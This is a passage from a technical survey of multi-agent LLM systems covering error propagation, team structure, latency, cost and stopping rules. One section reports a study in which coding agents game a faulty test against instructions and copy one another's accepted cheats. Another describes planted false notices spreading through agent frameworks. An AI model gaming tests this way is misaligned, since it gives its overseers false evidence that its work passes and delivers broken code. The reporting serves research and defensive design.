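In a one-way chain, an error passes through each agent once. When agents read one another's messages over several rounds, an error can return to the agent that made it and look like independent confirmation. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a model from epidemiology.

Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on a particular false claim in round t. An agent that relies on the claim drops it with probability δ, the recovery rate. Each agent it listens to can pass the claim on with probability β, the transmission rate. Treating these chances as independent gives

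sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The first term covers an agent that already relied on the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that did not already rely on it, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the agents it listens to passes the claim on.

While the claim is still rare, its spread multiplies by roughly 1 − δ + βρ each round. Here ρ measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. (It is the spectral radius of the matrix that records who reads whom.) The claim therefore spreads at first if

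βρ > δ

If five agents all read one another, ρ is 4. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, the claim grows by about 10% per round. If each agent instead reads only two neighbours in a ring, ρ is 2 and the claim shrinks by about 10% per round. Fewer connections, more sceptical agents or more frequent corrections can each move a group below the threshold.

The threshold does not account for errors that spread through a strictly one-way chain. There, ρ is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent, but a false claim can still pass from the first agent to the last.

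Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four kinds of network, and its curves closely matched the measured spread. The fitted recovery rates were between 0 and 0.025 per round, so the agents almost never dropped the claim on their own. At such low rates, nearly any group whose messages circulate is above the threshold, so the formula is little help in distinguishing safer designs from riskier ones.

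The researchers also planted an outdated notice about a data source in six agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent came to rely on it, even in some groups with a reviewer. In LangGraph, where a supervisor agent directs workers, a false notice given to the supervisor reached all the agents, while one given to a worker reached 9.7% of them on average. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

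These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes, because the researchers made the notice plausible and put it in the first agent's system instructions, which models learn to rely on. A wrong sum in another agent's message would have less authority and be easier to check.

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues put a filter between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It returns claims that contradict the record to the sender. Depending on the settings, it either sends uncertain claims to a verifier or passes them on with a warning. Xie and colleagues report that the filter kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. In the model, the filter lowers β and raises δ without changing the connections between agents.

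### Where teams help and where they hurt

Low transmission does not by itself make a team worth having. Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with the same tools, prompts and token budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose outputs an aggregator joins without comparing them
- a central team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results
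- a decentralised team, whose agents debate with one another
- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator and also lets agents talk among themselves

The table shows average success rates on three of the six benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Central | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% | 60.4% |
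| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 34.6% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 51.1% |

The central team's success rate in financial analysis was 80.8% higher than the single agent's, a gain of 28 percentage points. In planning, every team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. The best team beat the single agent by 9.2% at finding information on the web, 5.6% at office tasks and 1.7% at work in a computer terminal. Averaged over all tasks and teams, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent.

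Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before the orchestrator combines their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent crafts a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A central team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting needed doing. Their messages used up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning, so the losses in planning come at least partly from coordination rather than from spreading errors.

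Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each run's records, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Averaged over all benchmarks, the independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53.4%.

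Error amplification did little to explain which teams succeeded. In the study's regression, it had no significant effect on performance by itself (p = 0.658), though the evidence for an effect was stronger in combination with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.022). The study had only one amplification figure for each structure, so the regression could hardly separate amplification's effect from those of other differences between the structures. The independent agents also lacked a majority vote, so their poor results are not evidence against voting.

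The study's rule of thumb is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. However, debate helped on the office tasks even though the single agent already succeeded on 63% of them. The interaction behind the rule was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the relatedness of results on the same benchmark. The evidence better supports the view that teams help when the parts of a task are separate, and that a harness should test a single agent first.

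### Cheating that agents copy

Agents can also pick up ways of working from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that correct code would fail. Vaid instructed them not to write code to fit particular test inputs and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

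When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents whose record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% then cheated.

A false acceptance therefore did more harm here than letting one bad program through, because the rest of the team also learned to cheat from it. Catching the cheat undid only part of this harm. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the code cheated anyway. The share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

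Agents may read the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat, but the record also shows them working code they can copy. Changing only the label changed how many agents cheated, which supports the first explanation. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which fits the second.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted any cheating. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if the record showed it as accepted. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings. A note placed in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

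Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first exposure to a planted cheat, 30% of agents cheated when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings.

Cheating could carry over to a new problem with an empty record. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent may therefore limit the spread.

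Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task had the same kind of trap, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record is another obvious remedy, but the experiments did not test it.

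### Problems that no agent owns

A team can also miss a visible problem because no agent is assigned to look for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so each agent or team had to choose a balance.

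A model's capability did not consistently predict how much less safely a team chose than a single agent. With the stronger models, teams caught far fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, but the gap was about one point with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

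The teams ran the finished sepsis program on real data less often than single agents did, so they noticed its failures less often. When they did notice one, they were less likely to try to fix it, an example of what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each coder had a module to finish, and the failure belonged to none of the modules.

In a regression across the models, teams caught 24 percentage points fewer cases than single agents. The gap shrank to four points after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found a harmful result and tried to fix it. This supports their explanation, but the language model that labelled these behaviours had been told how each run ended, which could have influenced the labels. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task, where they consistently explained part of it only with Opus 4.7.

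Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. A group chat helped two of the stronger models somewhat on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and also to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file.

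The safety lead made testing and repair more likely. The document hardly changed either, but it apparently made the coders more cautious. Together they brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. In the news task with Opus 4.6, a gap of eight points between teams and single agents remained. The remedy also worked for teams of Opus 4.1 agents writing consulting proposals, with an independent ethics lead instead of a safety lead.

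## Latency, cost and when to stop

A loop that raises accuracy can still not be worth running. Every round takes time, costs money and adds calls that can fail, while the accuracy gain usually shrinks with each round.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

In a debate, no agent can start a new round until all of them have finished the last one. Suppose three agents work at the same time and each call takes 10 seconds on average. Suppose also that the times follow an exponential distribution, in which most calls are short, a few are long, and a call that has already run for a while needs as much further time, on average, as a new one. The first answer then arrives after 10/3 seconds on average, the second 10/2 seconds later and the third another 10 seconds after that:

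10/3 + 10/2 + 10/1 ≈ 18.3 seconds

Five rounds take about 92 seconds. A single agent making five passes would need 50 seconds, so waiting for the slowest agent in each round adds 42. If a hard question slows all three agents together, they finish closer to one another and the wait is shorter.

A vote among three agents needs only one round, or about 18 seconds. If the first two answers match, the third can't change the result, and the vote can end after about eight. A vote with as many responses as the debate needs 15 answers, and if the server can produce them all at once, the slowest arrives after about 33 seconds. (MAKER can collect its votes on one move in parallel too, but each move has to wait for the one before.)

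### Reading the other answers

If n agents each write L tokens per round and then read everyone's latest answer, one exchange adds n²L tokens of reading. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* points out that the total grows with the number of rounds times the square of the number of agents. Over five rounds (four exchanges) with 500-token answers, three agents write 7,500 tokens and read 18,000, while ten agents write 25,000 and read 200,000. If the prompts also keep the answers from all earlier rounds, the three agents read 45,000. This repeated reading is why debate used so many more tokens than self-correction in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments.

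Rereading old text takes little time if the server keeps it in processed form in a cache. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agent Claude Code with open Qwen and Gemma models on five benchmarks. Between 85% and 99.5% of the input came from the cache, and writing new tokens took over 90% of the models' time. But when too many agents shared a server, the cache no longer fitted in memory. The reused share fell from about 98% to between 17% and 27%, and each request generated text up to two-thirds more slowly. Caching helps less in a debate, because every round brings each agent new messages.

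### Timeouts, retries and deadlines

If each call fails or times out 1% of the time, independently of the others, 86% of 15-call debates (0.99¹⁵) finish without a failure. With one retry per call, the chance that both attempts fail is 0.01%, and 99.85% of debates finish.

The failure rate depends partly on the deadline. The table uses the same exponentially distributed call times, with an average of 10 seconds, and counts only timeouts as failures.

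| Deadline per attempt | Attempts that time out | 15 calls finish, no retries | 15 calls finish, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 13.5% | 11% | 76% |
| 30 seconds | 5.0% | 46% | 96% |
| 46 seconds | 1.0% | 86% | 99.85% |
| 60 seconds | 0.25% | 96% | 99.99% |

A 30-second deadline with one retry gives the same result as a 60-second deadline with none, because under this distribution starting again is no better than waiting. Retries help more when a call is stuck than when it is slow because the problem is hard, since retrying a slow call discards useful work. The harness can also continue with the agents that have answered. If two answers out of three are enough, a 1% failure rate per call stops only 0.15% of five-round debates.

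Retrying an action that keeps failing for the same reason only lengthens the run. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, Gemma got into such loops on data-analysis tasks when thinking mode was off. It tried 2,757 file edits, of which 95.4% failed, and one run lasted 786 turns. Its runs averaged 109 turns, compared with 18 in thinking mode. Error messages also stay in the prompt, so failed runs often carry more text. On terminal tasks in thinking mode, Qwen's failed runs averaged 79,000 tokens of context and its successful runs averaged 44,000.

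The output a harness returns when a late stage fails can matter more than the stage itself. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models write three programs per task and then choose one. Average accuracy was 8.6 points lower than with a single attempt, mostly because the choosing stage often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first finished program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points at no extra cost. Choosing the program that passed the most of the task's public examples gained 6.8 points and cut the cost by 12% to 49%, because it didn't need a model to judge the programs.

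### Measured time and energy

*The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) measured agents built on two Llama 3.1 models. The table compares a single chat reply with Reflexion, which retries after reflecting, and LATS, which explores several branches of reasoning in parallel. The agents answered questions from HotpotQA.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Time per request | GPU energy per request |
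|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, single chat reply | – | 4 seconds | 0.32 Wh |
| 8B, Reflexion | 38% | 649 seconds | 41.5 Wh |
| 8B, LATS | 80% | 381 seconds | 22.8 Wh |
| 70B, single chat reply | – | 6 seconds | 2.55 Wh |
| 70B, Reflexion | 67% | 720 seconds | 348 Wh |
| 70B, LATS | 82% | 306 seconds | 158 Wh |

The agents used 62 to 137 times as much energy as a chat reply. These figures are high because the researchers chose the most accurate settings and ran one request at a time, whereas a commercial server would process many together. The chat replies also answered different, mostly easier requests. In the table, the small model with parallel search was more accurate than the large one with repeated reflection and used about a fifteenth of the energy.

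As Kim and colleagues raised the limit on iterations, accuracy and average time levelled off, but the time within which 95% of requests finished kept rising in proportion to the limit. The agent used every allowed iteration on a few questions it could not solve. A lower limit would therefore shorten the longest waits with little loss of accuracy.

Tool calls took 30% of the time in that study and between 2% and 29% in the newer measurements by Yuan and colleagues, so limiting tokens does not limit total time, as *Timely Machine* (2026) notes. Running independent tool calls in parallel can help. In *KAIJU* (2026), the fastest of the modes that planned their calls in advance averaged 9.5 seconds on complex queries, compared with 28.9 seconds for an agent that chose one step at a time. The step-by-step agent also ran out of room in its prompt on two of ten computational queries, but it was slightly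 faster on simple queries because it did not have to write a plan.

Measuring only the GPUs understates the energy agents use. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured an average of 1,406 watts for a whole system during agentic coding, and GPU readings missed about 44% of the energy. Later turns tended to take longer and use more energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared ways of organising software tasks and found that a model without an agent loop usually used the least energy and a group of agents never did.

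### One long run or several short ones

A fixed budget can go to one agent that keeps revising or to several independent attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten runs, each a tenth as long, using six models ranging from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A task counted as solved if any submission in any run was correct.

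| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal tasks (TerminalBench) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |
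| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |

Ten runs help only once each has enough tokens to make progress. Answering a question takes few tokens, but a task that requires the agent to explore files and run programs takes millions. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs on FrontierMath, although the test had only 12 problems. The scoring also assumes that something can pick out the right answer, so the gain from ten runs would be smaller without a reliable checker.

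*The Sequential Edge* (2025) found the opposite on graduate-level science questions. With equal budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, successive refinement by Qwen3-30B beat a vote among parallel answers by 6.6 to 8.9 points. Splitting such small budgets among parallel attempts may have left each attempt too short. These budgets are all below the lowest crossover point in the table, though the tasks and models differ.

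Yang and colleagues capped revision and parallel attempts each at four times the tokens of a single answer and recorded what each cost. On 60 competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 77% with one answer (5 cents per problem), 80% after a critique and revision (10 cents), and 87% when it chose among three answers (18 cents). Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95% with a single answer for 10 cents per problem. At DeepSeek's half-price off-peak rate, choosing among three answers was slightly cheaper than Opus but less accurate. Developers should therefore check the cost of a better model before adding rounds.

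Revision did the most harm in tasks where actions have lasting effects. When DeepSeek reviewed its progress after every two steps of a workflow across several apps, it completed 55 of 160 tasks, down from 78.

### A stopping rule from retention and repair rates

The two-state model of revision shows when a further round stops paying for itself. If k is the retention rate, r the repair rate, A(0) the starting accuracy and U the long-run accuracy, the gain from round t is

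A(t) − A(t−1) = (1 − k + r)(k − r)ᵗ⁻¹(U − A(0))

When k is larger than r, each gain in accuracy is k − r times the one before. In the earlier example, where k is 0.95 and r is 0.20, each gain is three-quarters of the previous one.

| Round | Gain in points | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 65.0% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 68.8% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 71.6% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 73.7% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 75.3% |

A round is worth running if the accuracy it adds, multiplied by the value of correcting a wrong answer, exceeds its cost. Suppose a round costs one cent, including the cost of the delay, and a correct answer is worth 50 cents more than a wrong one. The round then has to add at least two percentage points of accuracy to cover its cost, so the loop should stop after four rounds, even though more rounds would still raise accuracy.

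A small error in the estimated rates can change the result. If r is 0.15 instead of 0.20, the gains are 3.0, 2.4 and 1.9 points, and the loop should stop after two rounds. A mixture of easy and hard questions causes a larger error. In the earlier example with 100 of each, the rates from the first pass predict gains above two points for six passes. The actual gains are 8.0, 3.2 and 0.9 points, so the loop should stop after two. By the sixth pass, accuracy would fall from 61.2% to 60.3%. Measuring the gain of every round on questions with known answers is safer than projecting it from the first round.

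The number of attempts needed to get most of the benefit from iteration varies widely between tasks. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted the submissions needed to reach 90% of the total improvement. Three or four were enough in software repair, research mathematics and medicine, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. Terminal tasks took five when the model was told whether each answer was right and 14 when it was not. Without that feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except the terminal tasks ended because the model gave equivalent answers three times in a row. Stopping when answers repeat is sensible, but the last answer is not always the best one. On the medical questions, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

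### Spending more only on uncertain questions

With a fixed number of rounds, every question gets the same amount of debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* instead starts with one agent and adds a second only if the first seems unsure. The test is whether the model gave a low probability to any token in its answer, or spread the probability over many candidate tokens. If so, the second agent looks for errors and the first revises. More agents join only if the doubt remains.

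With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method solved 87.2% of the MATH-500 problems and used 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote among seven answers solved 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a debate among three agents solved 74.8% with 11,800. With GPT-4.1 mini, all three were within half a point of one another, so the saving in tokens is better established than any gain in accuracy. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that use a browser, adding computation only when votes on the next action are split.

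Other methods use the debate itself to decide when to stop. The two agents in *HCP-MAD* (2026) stop when they agree. If they keep swapping answers, or each keeps its own, the system passes the question to a further stage, because more rounds would only repeat the pattern.

A simple limit may work as well. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested debates among eight copies of GPT-4o mini, each of which read two other agents' answers per round, and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

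| When the debate stops | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| After 14 rounds | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| After three rounds | 77.3% | 12,400 |
| When the majority answer has stayed the same twice in a row | 76.1% | 13,800 |
| When it has stayed the same twice and few agents disagree or switch | 77.2% | 18,600 |

The adaptive rules needed two unchanged results in a row, so they could never stop before round three, where the fixed limit stopped every debate. They therefore couldn't use fewer tokens than the fixed limit, even on the easiest questions. With the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, stopping after round three gave higher scores than the full debate on all three benchmarks tested and used less than a quarter of the tokens. GPT-4.1 was an exception in school arithmetic, where stopping after round three lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 91.3%.

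After deciding when to stop, a debate system must still choose which answer to return. In *Meta-Moderator* (2026), a trained model that both ended the debate and chose the answer scored 67.2% on MMLU exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B. When the model only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, the score was 62.4%.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Most of these rules treat confidence or agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Suppose three agents agree at once on 80 of 100 questions, and 72 of those answers are correct. A system that debates only the other 20 questions can reach at most 92% accuracy, because it never rechecks the eight wrong answers the agents agreed on. Stopping when confidence is high also leaves errors uncorrected. In the tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, about 15% of the answers in the most confident group were wrong.

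Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, built a stopping rule that takes this into account. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debate, and after each round a judge model scores their agreement from 0 to 1. From a set of trial questions, the system estimates how likely each score is when the agreement is useful (f₁) and when it is not (f₀). It then adds up the evidence over the rounds:

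Λ = log(f₁(s₁)/f₀(s₁)) + log(f₁(s₂)/f₀(s₂)) + …

With error rates set at 5%, the debate stops when Λ rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94, which are odds of 19 to 1 either way. If Λ crosses neither threshold, the debate stops after eight rounds.

On school arithmetic, the stopping rule ended debates after an average of 1.01 rounds, so the system was close to a vote plus a judge. It used about four calls per question and was right 97% of the time, while a fixed five-round debate used 15 calls and was right 99% of the time. On MMLU, the judge gave nearly the same scores whether the agents agreed on a right answer or a wrong one, so the evidence rarely built up enough to stop the debate. The debate ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions and used 2.1 times as many calls as the fixed debate, with about the same accuracy. A rule based only on agreement would have stopped early, with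 no warning that the signal was useless.

The trial sets had only 40 questions each. At the accuracies Morandi reports, one would expect two or three wrong answers in the MMLU set and perhaps one or none in the arithmetic set, which is very little evidence of what agreement on a wrong answer looks like.
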